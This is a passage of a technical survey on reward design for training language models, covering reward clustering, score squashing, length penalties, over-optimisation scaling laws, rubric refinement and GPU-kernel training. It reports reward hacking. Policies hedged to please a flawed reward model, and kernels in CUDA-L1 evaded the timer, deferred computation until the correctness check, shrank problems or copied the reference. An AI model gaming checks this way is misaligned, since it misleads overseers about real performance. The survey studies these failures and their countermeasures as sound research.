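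A larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability. With a tolerance of εs, where ε is between 0 and 1, discriminative ability between neighbouring levels is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). Their average is highest when the tolerance is two thirds of s, which gives a discriminative ability of 78 per cent and a specificity of 89 per cent. Rounding every score to the centre of its level would make both 100 per cent.

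Rounding works less well if the errors follow a bell curve, because scores from different levels then overlap. Suppose there are two levels whose centres are four standard deviations apart. Raw scores rank 99.8 per cent of unequal pairs correctly. A pass/fail cut-off halfway between the centres ranks 95.5 per cent of them correctly and treats 95.6 per cent of equal pairs as equal. If the centres are only two standard deviations apart, the cut-off lowers correct rankings from 92 to 71 per cent and still splits 27 per cent of equal pairs. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the average of discriminative ability and specificity still improves at every tolerance below s. That average gives both properties equal weight, which may not suit a task where correct rankings matter more.

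### Useful and harmful variance

Viswanathan and colleagues argue that reward variance between answers of different quality helps training, while variance between equally good answers harms it. They use this distinction to reconcile the case for reducing differences between scores with Razin and colleagues' finding that low reward variance slows learning. The total reward variance is the sum of these two kinds of variance. If a policy gave the seven Wimbledon answers equally often, the total would be about 63, and about 38 of that, or 60 per cent, would come from differences between answers of the same quality.

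Both parts count in Razin and colleagues' theorem, so both lower the minimum training time, but only the first moves the policy towards better answers. Their experiments could not separate the two parts, because they used ArmoRM's continuous scores as true quality. By that standard, hardly any two answers are equally good, and if ArmoRM gives different scores to two answers that are in fact equally good, the difference counts as real. Of the four reward models that Viswanathan and colleagues tested on a benchmark, ArmoRM had the lowest specificity.

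### Grouping scores that may be equal

In practice, nobody knows where one level of quality ends and the next begins. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate these boundaries with *reward clustering*, which works with an existing reward model and needs no further training.

The method starts by estimating how uncertain the reward model is about each answer. It scores the answer four times with *dropout*, which randomly switches off a small part of the network on each pass, here 2 per cent. The spread of the four scores is the estimate of uncertainty. For every pair of answers, the method then calculates the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ:

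P = Φ((Δ − g)/σ) − Φ((−Δ − g)/σ)

where g is the gap between the two scores, σ is the standard deviation of that gap, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. It merges answers into a group only if this probability exceeds a chosen cut-off for every pair in the group. Finally, it ranks the groups by average score and gives them whole-number rewards in order.

Suppose four answers score −1, −4, −15 and −17, each with a standard deviation of 3. For the Skywork reward models, Δ was 10 and the cut-off was 80 per cent, so neighbouring answers need an 80 per cent chance of being within 10 points of each other to be grouped. The chance is 95 per cent for the top two answers, 41 per cent for the middle two and 97 per cent for the bottom two. The method therefore forms two groups, and gives the top two answers a reward of 1 and the bottom two a reward of 0. The advantages change from +1.20, +0.76, −0.84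 and −1.13 to +1, +1, −1 and −1.

The method discards the size of the gaps between groups, so a terrible answer may rank only one step below a mediocre one. It can also put two equally good answers in different groups, so that their rewards differ by a full step. Both problems depend on Δ and the cut-off, which Viswanathan and colleagues chose for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts.

They tested the method on the ties domain of *RewardBench 2* and counted two scores as tied if the gap between them was at most 10 per cent of the spread of scores for that prompt.

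| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Grouped | Specificity, raw | Grouped | Benchmark's own score, raw | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% | 80.2 | 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% | 71.4 | 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% | 67.7 | 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% | 49.4 | 43.7 |

Grouping improved specificity for all four reward models but lowered the benchmark's own score. That score depends mainly on whether every correct answer beats every wrong one, so one tie between a right and a wrong answer makes the whole prompt count as a failure. Specificity is calculated as if all wrong answers to a prompt were equally bad, which may make the raw scores look more oversensitive than they are. Increasing the dropout passes from 3 to 12 made almost no difference. But Skywork V1's specificity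 with the usual four passes was only 43.6 per cent in that comparison, against 52.5 per cent in the main results, so the improvement may depend on other settings.

### Training on grouped scores

Viswanathan and colleagues then built reward models with a known flaw, to see whether grouping would stop a policy from exploiting it. Most of the training pairs contrasted an answer that followed an instruction with one that didn't. The rest contrasted two equally correct answers and marked the one with more hedging, such as "possibly" and "maybe", as better. These pairs were 10 per cent of the data for one model and 20 per cent for another.

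With 20 per cent, policies trained on the raw scores improved at first, then got worse at following instructions as they hedged more and more. By step 112, one of them answered a riddle with "You could be a Casino possibly" and kept hedging from there. A policy trained on grouped scores had settled on "I am a Casino" by step 64, with only a little hedging afterwards. Training on the raw scores did less damage with 10 per cent. Clipping the scores worked well with 10 per cent but very badly with 20.

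In the experiment, grouping suppressed a weak preference that the researchers knew was worthless. With an ordinary reward model, a small gap in scores might reflect a slight but real improvement, such as a clearer explanation, and grouping would suppress that too.

In a more realistic experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of instruction-following, mathematics and everyday prompts. The 24 comparisons covered four reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three benchmarks, with three runs for each setting. Grouped scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons, and the other 14 showed no significant difference. The table gives average accuracy on MATH, where the model scored 47.2 per cent before training.

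| Reward model | Weak KL penalty, raw | Grouped | Strong KL penalty, raw | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

The gains on MATH came mostly from GRM and ArmoRM, which had the lower discriminative ability. With the Skywork models, grouping gained at most 1.6 points. With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, the result was 18 points lower with grouped scores, but this doesn't count as significantly worse because the three runs had a standard deviation of 28 points. In one of those runs, the policy answered the example problems in the prompt instead of the question. Some policies trained on raw scores failed in the same way, which may account for part of the large gain with ArmoRM. One standard deviation is also a lenient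 threshold for significance with only three runs.

The extra passes through the reward model increased training time by about 15 per cent, as throughput fell from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute. All the training experiments used one starting model and one algorithm, GRPO. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that grouping could slow learning and thereby lower a model's peak ability. Changing the division step in GRPO instead would take less compute, and comparing the two remedies would show how much of the benefit comes from grouping itself.

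### Clipping and squashing scores

Clipping, which DQN used for Atari scores, creates ties only at the extremes. When Viswanathan and colleagues clipped the most extreme 20 per cent of scores on the benchmark, specificity rose by 2 points for Skywork V1 and fell by 2 to 8 points for the other three.

*Squashing* is a gentler alternative that keeps every score in order but shrinks differences between high scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the transformation

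log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer and σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry model, so σ(r − r_ref) is the predicted probability that people prefer the new answer to the reference. Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent of the time. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by 10. After the transformation, it multiplies them by only 1.01. This seems more sensible, since a learned reward model probably can't tell such answers apart reliably.

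The transformation is nearly linear below the reference and flattens above it, so if the reference is too low, almost every answer falls in the flat part. When training for helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting policy and set the reference to an estimate of the answers' 85th-percentile score. The scores also need centring because Bradley–Terry training leaves their overall level arbitrary for each prompt.

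Squashing also stops a high score on one quality from making up for a low score on another when developers add the scores together. Suppose one answer has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has a 45 per cent chance on helpfulness and a 99 per cent chance on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but after squashing, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with PPO, squashing reduced reward hacking and gave larger improvements for the same distance from the starting policy.

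*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm and uses σ(r − r_ref) itself, averaged over several reference answers, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared this reward with other treatments while training Gemma2-2B with PPO. The table shows how often a judge preferred each policy to the starting model on AlpacaEval after one epoch, adjusted for length. A score of 50 per cent means no improvement.

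| Treatment of the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Subtract the running mean and divide by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescale between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits depended on the running mean, so the ceiling could rise with the scores. A fixed ceiling did reduce reward hacking in a separate test. The raw-score policy's win rate was near zero partly because the researchers measured it after the policy had collapsed. Fu and colleagues say the sigmoid did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run, but mainly kept the policy good for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. The researchers also found that the reward model's predicted probability of beating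 the reference became unreliable above about 80 per cent, which is where the sigmoid starts to flatten.

The sigmoid helped less with GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B's final win rate was about 62 per cent with the sigmoid and 52 per cent without it, but Qwen3-4B's was 81 per cent with it and 84 per cent without. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference between PPO and GRPO mainly to PPO's additional network for predicting rewards, which large scores can destabilise. GRPO doesn't have this network.

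GRPO's division can also undo much of the squashing. Suppose four answers score 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 points above the reference. The sigmoid compresses these scores to between 0.982 and 0.996, but the division spreads them out again, giving advantages of −1.53, −0.20, +0.62 and +1.11. The raw scores would give −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Squashing therefore does little to stop GRPO from amplifying differences between answers that all score high.

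Without the division, squashing can instead make the advantages too small. In *SHIFT* (2026), which trains a video-generation model, the reward model's raw scores were often so far from zero that the sigmoid mapped nearly all of them close to 0 or 1. The advantages shrank almost to zero and learning stalled. *SHIFT* went back to the raw scores and clipped the advantages, which limits the size of each update but leaves moderate differences intact.

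### Length penalties that reverse an advantage

Small gaps between scores also leave a reward vulnerable to adjustments for length. Weng and colleagues point out that adjusting one answer's reward shifts the group's mean, and so affects every answer in the group. If answer i has reward rᵢ and adjustment δᵢ, its advantage has the same sign as

(rᵢ − mean r) + (δᵢ − mean δ)

Suppose four answers score 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, and the first gets a bonus of 0.08 for being short.

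| Score | Bonus | Distance from the mean before the bonus | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| 0.82 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 0.84 | 0 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.86 | 0 | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Training now favours the worst answer most, and it discourages the second-best answer even though that answer's reward is unchanged. If the rewards were 0, 0, 1 and 1, the same bonus would not change the sign of any answer's advantage. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't prevent these reversals, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign.

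Weng and colleagues applied one length adjustment, which multiplies each reward by a factor that depends on the answer's length, to stored answers. With graded rewards, an average of 11.73 per cent of advantages changed sign. The rate was 5.1 per cent for a reward model, 11.5 per cent for a judge that gave one overall score and 18.6 per cent for a judge with a rubric. When the same scores were converted to pass/fail in four different ways, the rates were between 0.1 and 0.7 per cent. The comparison measures how easily the signs change, but it doesn't show whether a policy trained on pass/fail rewards would have been better.

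Further training runs show that the reversals matter. Weng and colleagues used each method to shorten Qwen3-4B's answers by about a third and measured how much of the improvement from ordinary training remained.

| Method | Share of improvement kept | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the rewards for length | 75.5% | 32.9% |
| Same, but set reversed advantages to zero | 86.8% | 32.5% |
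| Same, but restore the sign of reversed advantages | 83.6% | 30.9% |
| Same, but restore reversed advantages in full | 80.0% | 31.4% |
| Add a bonus only to shorter answers with positive advantages | 102.0% | 32.4% |

Correcting the reversals recovered at most 11 of the 26 points between the first method and the last, so the reversals explain only part of the damage. The last method also varies its bonus by group, making it larger when the good answers have similar scores and smaller when one is clearly better than the others. With a fixed bonus, no advantage changed sign, but the policy kept only 82.0 per cent of the improvement.

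## What limits how far training can keep improving?

Training against any reward eventually stops improving the policy, usually for one of three reasons. Most outcomes may already earn the top score, the reward may no longer rank the best outcomes correctly, or the policy may no longer produce anything better for the reward to reinforce.

Developers can usually tell these apart with a second measure of quality that is not used in training, such as expert ratings of a small sample.

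| Stopping point | Training reward | Second measure | Attempts at one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale runs out | Near its maximum | Flat | Mostly tied at the top |
| Ranking fails | Still rising | Flat or falling | Scores differ, but not because of quality |
| Policy stalls | Flat, below its maximum | Flat | All about equally good |

Adding levels above the current top score helps only if some attempts that already get that score are better than others. If the reward ranks attempts incorrectly, extra levels give the policy more errors to exploit. If the policy has stopped producing better attempts, none will reach the new levels.

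### Over-optimisation curves

*Over-optimisation* means pursuing a reward so far that true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure it systematically. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality. They had this "gold" model label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the scores the gold model gave the policy's answers.

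The gain in gold score followed a different formula for each method of optimisation:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, quality peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then matched the results of a test with 60,000.

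Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

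Simple random error can't explain the fall. Suppose each score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. An extra point of score then brings, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points of quality. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is illusory, but quality still rises whenever the score does. The errors must therefore behave in some other way. One possibility is that the policy finds kinds of answers that the reward model never learned to judge.

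### What later work changed

Combining several reward models can delay or prevent the fall. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds. The reward was either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. An answer that exploits an error in one copy then gets a low score unless the others share the error.

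With best-of-n sampling, neither method over-optimised, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong and the researchers sampled 12,500 answers per prompt. With PPO, the ensemble also needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, even though they use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

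Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only a share p of those are relevant to any one prompt, so the data can't support a better choice than roughly the best of 2pM answers. A policy within a KL divergence K of its starting point can't do better than roughly the best of e^K answers. Together these give

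gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons, and one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm is then 6.4, so increasing the KL divergence beyond 6.4 does not raise the bound. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit on useful divergence to 8.7, but would increase the greatest possible gain by only 17 per cent.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, peak quality was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). Using M or √M instead fitted much worse. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), so the exact form is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one.

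In their theory, quality levels off instead of falling, because the reward is the best estimate the comparisons allow and gives unfamiliar answers an average score. A real reward model may give some unfamiliar answers very high scores, which would explain why training can make the policy worse.

### Why errors among the best answers matter most

A reward model's errors do different amounts of damage depending on where they fall. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). Let an answer's true quality be the share u of the starting policy's answers that it beats, so that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the reward equals u, the share of the trained policy's probability that falls on the best fraction c of answers is

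∫ from 1−c to 1 of exp(u/β) du ÷ ∫ from 0 to 1 of exp(u/β) du = (e^(1/β) − e^((1−c)/β)) / (e^(1/β) − 1)

With β at 0.1, the top tenth of answers gets (e¹⁰ − e⁹)/(e¹⁰ − 1), or 63 per cent. The bottom half gets 0.7 per cent, so the order of the answers within it hardly matters.

Zhang and colleagues then reverse the ranking in part of the range. If the reward reverses only the worst half, the best answers still score highest. If it reverses only the best half, the median answer gets the top score and the truly best answer gets a middling one. Their theorem gives these chances that the trained policy's answer beats one from the starting policy:

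| β | KL divergence | Correct ranking | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

The last column rises and then falls, like the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Early in training, the reward is useful even though it ranks the best half of answers in reverse, because it still separates good answers from bad ones. As β falls, the policy concentrates on the answers with the highest reward, which are actually of average quality, and its win rate returns towards 50 per cent. By contrast, a reward that ranks only the top tenth correctly comes close to the ideal curve once the KL divergence is moderate.

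The theorem assumes that the faulty reward has the same spread of scores as the correct one and that training reaches the exact optimum. It is consistent with Shang and colleagues' argument that misranking two poor answers does little harm.

### Refining rubrics with excellent answers

Excellent answers are rare among the policy's own attempts, so a reward model's training data contains few of them. Stronger models can supply more, but a reward model trained on those may learn to reward the stronger models' style instead of what makes the answers good. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 answers from stronger models to a Bradley–Terry model's training data, the policy trained with it did no better. They therefore used rubrics, which can leave style out of the score but often give two excellent answers the same score.

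Their method refines the rubric for each prompt in a loop:

1. Score a pool of answers from stronger models with the current rubric.
2. Take the two answers with the highest scores.
3. Ask a language model what distinguishes them, and add or revise criteria to capture the difference.
4. Score the pool again with the new rubric and repeat.

In one medical example, two strong answers tied until the loop added a criterion requiring the response to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

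Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rubrics at different stages of refinement. The pairs of "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the pairs of "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse pool contained 16 answers per prompt from a wider set of models. The table shows results for health questions, with win rates measured against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The last two columns give the rubrics' accuracy on pairs of stronger and weaker answers, with ties counted as wrong.

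| Rubrics | Win rate | HealthBench | Accuracy, stronger answers | Accuracy, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on one great pair | 26.5% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 35.1% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

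Before training, the model's win rate was 10.8 per cent. Refining the rubrics also delayed over-optimisation. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined on one pair, the win rate peaked early and then dropped quickly, while with the most refined rubrics it didn't drop until late in training.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates, so part of the improvement may reflect its own preferences. The researchers deliberately used the same model for both to rule out a mismatch between the rubrics and the judge. The smaller gain of 5 points on HealthBench is better evidence of real progress because experts wrote its criteria.

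The diverse pairs produced the best policy even though their rubrics were slightly less accurate on the stronger answers than the rubrics from four great pairs, so accuracy on those answers doesn't fully explain the results either. The refined rubrics in this comparison also contain information from stronger models. Training the policy to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers alone gave a win rate of 25.8 per cent, higher than reinforcement learning with the initial rubrics.

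### Scores with no fixed maximum

Some tasks have a natural score with no fixed maximum. A *GPU kernel* is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor. Its *speed-up* is the time a reference program takes divided by the time the new one takes, so a correct kernel can always score higher by running faster. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 kernel-writing tasks, with reference programs written using the PyTorch library.

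Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, with the reward

0.3 + speed-up

for a correct kernel and 0 for an incorrect one. Their first version wrote each kernel in a single attempt, and its reward levelled off after 50 steps. The scale had plenty of room left, so the policy had stalled. Baronio and colleagues give two likely reasons. Many kernels were one small fix away from working but earned nothing, and the policy wrote safe kernels instead of risking faster ones.

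They then let the policy revise each kernel over four turns, using the results of compiling and running it. The reward for each turn was its own score plus the later scores, discounted by a factor of 0.4 per turn. Suppose the first kernel fails, the second runs at half the reference speed and the third is twice as fast as the reference. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 2.3, so the reward for the first turn is 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 2.3 = 0.69. With this change, the reward rose steadily during training.

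| Model | Tasks with a correct kernel | Mean speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56% | 0.53 |
| Trained on single attempts | 82% | 0.85 |
| Trained on revisions | 82% | 1.10 |

(Each model had 16 parallel attempts with eight turns each, and the speed-up counts the fastest correct kernel, or zero if there was none.)

Longer training still failed because the model began to write nonsense. An early sign was that it opened its reasoning with phrases like "Okay Amigos" instead of a plain "Okay". Such instability can end a run before it reaches any of the three stopping points.

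### Cheating at the top of the scale

When a score has no upper limit, a measurement error can raise the reward without limit. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the speed-up itself as the reward and found that 82 of the 250 kernels had exploited the timer. The timer covered only the GPU's main queue of work, so these kernels moved their computation to other queues, where it went unmeasured. The average speed-up appeared to be 18-fold. Other kernels returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check accessed the result. Others shrank the problem before solving it.

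A kernel that cheats in this way can score higher than any that doesn't, so the errors occur where Zhang and colleagues' analysis predicts the most damage. Li and colleagues corrected the timer and added a language model that inspects any kernel with a sudden jump in reward. They also limited how far a reward could rise above the average. The final kernels had a mean speed-up of 3.12 but a median of 1.42, because a few sped up far more than the rest, one by a factor of 120. *CUDA-L1* trained and tested on the same 250 tasks, so these figures don't measure how well it would optimise new programs.

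Weaker models may be more likely to cheat. In early experiments for *Kevin*, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. When every honest attempt fails, only the copies earn a positive reward, so GRPO strongly reinforces them.

Some developers have put a ceiling back on the reward. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) scores speed-ups on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1x to 2x earns as much as going from 8x to 16x. Speed-ups beyond 16x earn nothing extra. This is meant to stop a few extreme results from dominating training.

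In the largest of these projects, a much coarser reward did better than rewarding the raw speed-up. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 230-billion-parameter ByteDance model with four reward levels. An incorrect kernel gets −1 and a correct one gets 1. A kernel more than 5 per cent faster than ordinary PyTorch gets 2, and one that also beats PyTorch's automatic optimiser, torch.compile, by more than 5 per cent gets 3.

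| Reward | Correct | Faster than torch.compile | Typical speed-up over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speed-up | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| Four levels | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

Dai and colleagues explain that some operations are far easier to speed up than others, so the raw speed-up ratio favours easy kernels and is sensitive to outliers. Their use of PPO may have added to the problem because, unlike GRPO, it doesn't rescale rewards within each task. A task that allows a speed-up of 50 could therefore produce much larger updates than one that allows 1.2, similar to the trouble Atari scores caused for DQN.

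Under the four-level reward, a kernel that beats torch.compile by 6 per cent earns the same 3 points as one that runs twice as fast. Even so, the typical kernel was more than twice as fast as torch.compile. By learning to clear the threshold on many different tasks, the policy apparently picked up techniques that often went well beyond it. But if the policy came to clear the threshold on nearly every training task too, most attempts would earn the maximum 3 points, and the reward would seldom distinguish faster kernels from slower ones.

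### Training for one record

In mathematics and engineering, the aim is sometimes a single result better than any known one. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model on only the problem they want to solve. Each run made 25,600 attempts with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and cost about $500. The reward was 1/runtime for kernels and 1/bound for problems where a smaller bound is better.

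One of these was Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 1955, which asks how evenly the differences between two halves of a set of whole numbers can be spread. The best human bound was 0.380927, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had lowered it to 0.380924. The new method reached 0.380876. That raises the reward by 0.013 per cent over AlphaEvolve's, so training a policy to improve its average score does little to steer it towards the lower bound. Mathematicians have proved that no bound can go below 0.379005, so even this score has a limit.

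Training for the best attempt can favour a different policy from training for the average. Suppose one policy always writes kernels with a speed-up of 1, while another gets a speed-up of 3 in a tenth of its attempts and fails in the rest, scoring 0. The first has the higher average, 1 compared with 0.3. But with 16 attempts, the second has an 81 per cent chance of at least one success, so its best result averages 2.4.

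Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore replace the average reward with the *entropic objective*

log E[ exp(κ · r) ]

This behaves like the average when κ is small, and the highest rewards increasingly dominate as κ grows. The advantage of an attempt is exp(κ · r) divided by its average over the group, minus 1. Two of the four kernels in the table are no faster than the reference.

| Speed-up | GRPO advantage | Entropic, κ = 4.4 | Entropic, κ = 10 |
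|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (two kernels) | −0.99 | −0.97 | −1.00 |
| 1.8 | +0.77 | +0.15 | −0.52 |
| 2.0 | +1.21 | +1.78 | +2.52 |

GRPO encourages both fast kernels, while the entropic objective concentrates on the fastest and, with κ at 10, discourages the second fastest. A large κ made training unstable early on, and a small one made the advantages vanish later as improvements shrank. The method therefore adjusts κ for each group so that the weights are about equally concentrated in every group. A later version sets κ so that the weights are as concentrated as they would be if half the attempts were dropped and the rest weighted equally. This gives the κ of 4.4 in the table.

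Because κ adapts to the gaps between rewards, a tiny improvement can still produce a strong update, but so can a tiny measurement error. An objective that favours the highest score also favours the luckiest measurement. This is a concern when the reward is based on a runtime, but not when it is based on a mathematical bound that a program can calculate exactly.

An experiment on one kernel task separated the effect of the objective from the effect of reusing earlier solutions. With reuse, each group of attempts starts from a promising solution found earlier in the run. The method more often chooses solutions that have led to good results or that it has rarely tried. The best human-written kernel took 1,371 microseconds.

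| Training | Attempts start from | Fastest kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, κ adjusted | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| Entropic, κ fixed | Earlier solutions | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| None | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Entropic, κ adjusted | Scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | Scratch | 5,329 |
| None | Scratch | 5,352 |

Neither objective helped much when starting from scratch, because the policy almost never wrote a kernel worth reinforcing. Reuse overcame this stall, and the choice of objective made a large difference only after that. Each row shows the best kernel of a run, so luck may account for some of the smaller gaps. On the Erdős problem, 25,600 attempts without training reached a bound of 0.380906, achieving over a third of the improvement on AlphaEvolve's bound.

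The method did not set a record on every problem. It didn't beat the best human entry on a second kernel task, and on one inequality its bound of 0.959 fell short of AlphaEvolve's 0.961. In packing 26 circles into a square, it matched the best known total radius of 2.635983. Two other systems had reached the same figure and a third had come within 0.000001 of it, so this may be the best possible packing.

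### Keeping the policy from settling too early

Favouring the best attempts can steer training away from a direction that scores poorly now but might lead to a better solution later. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds an exploration bonus to the same kind of training. A small network learns to predict how the policy's internal state will change with each token. A token gets the bonus if the network predicts that change poorly and the token wasn't the policy's most likely choice. The weight of the bonus shrinks during training.

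The bonus improved average results over three runs on five of six mathematical problems, by up to 18.3 per cent. On the sixth, circle packing, the result stayed at the best known value. The programs also varied more in structure. Feng and colleagues caution that a poor prediction doesn't prove an idea is new, and that greater variety in code doesn't show why the results improved.

Training with verifiable rewards can make the best of many attempts worse, and *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) counters this by training directly for the highest reward among k attempts. Continuous rewards were crucial to this method. With pass/fail rewards, the highest reward depends only on whether any attempt succeeded, so it can't increase once one does.

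Even when developers will keep only the best result, rewarding the other results too can work better. Baronio and colleagues credited each turn of revision with either the discounted sum of later scores or the highest discounted later score. The sum, with a discount factor of 0.4, did best with eight turns, while the maximum, with a factor of 0.8, did better with fewer turns.

### Renewing the score

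When training stops improving the policy, developers can change what they measure. If the policy already scores near the top of the scale, they can add harder tasks. Baronio and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on easy kernels, and its reward soon levelled off. They then switched to a stronger model and a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Dai and colleagues had a language model create tasks by chaining up to five PyTorch operations. Chaining makes tasks usefully harder because the fastest program for a chain usually isn't the fastest program for each step run in turn. They removed tasks that were trivial, too slow, random in their results or too similar to the test set, which left 6,000.

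If the ranking has failed, the reward needs new information about the best outcomes. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, doubling the number of comparisons allows the KL divergence to grow by only about 0.7. But their proof assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of quality. Comparing the current policy's best answers with each other could help more, since errors in ranking those answers matter most. Meta partly did this by repeatedly collecting preferences on answers from the latest Llama 2-Chat.

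Rubrics can change in the same way. Zhang and colleagues refined theirs before training, and over-optimisation still appeared eventually. Once the trained policy's best answers start to get the same score, a developer could repeat the refinement using those answers. This requires a judge that can tell them apart, which is harder to find when the policy is already among the strongest models available. The developer would then have to rely on human experts or measured results to distinguish the answers.

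Checks against cheating also need updating. Li and colleagues keep a database of known tricks and add each new one they detect. When a kernel's reward jumps, a model inspects the kernel and is given the three most similar cases from the database.

After any of these changes, new rewards cannot be compared with old ones. A policy may score lower on harder tasks or under a stricter rubric even though it has improved. Developers therefore need a fixed set of test problems, scored the same way throughout, to see whether the change has helped.
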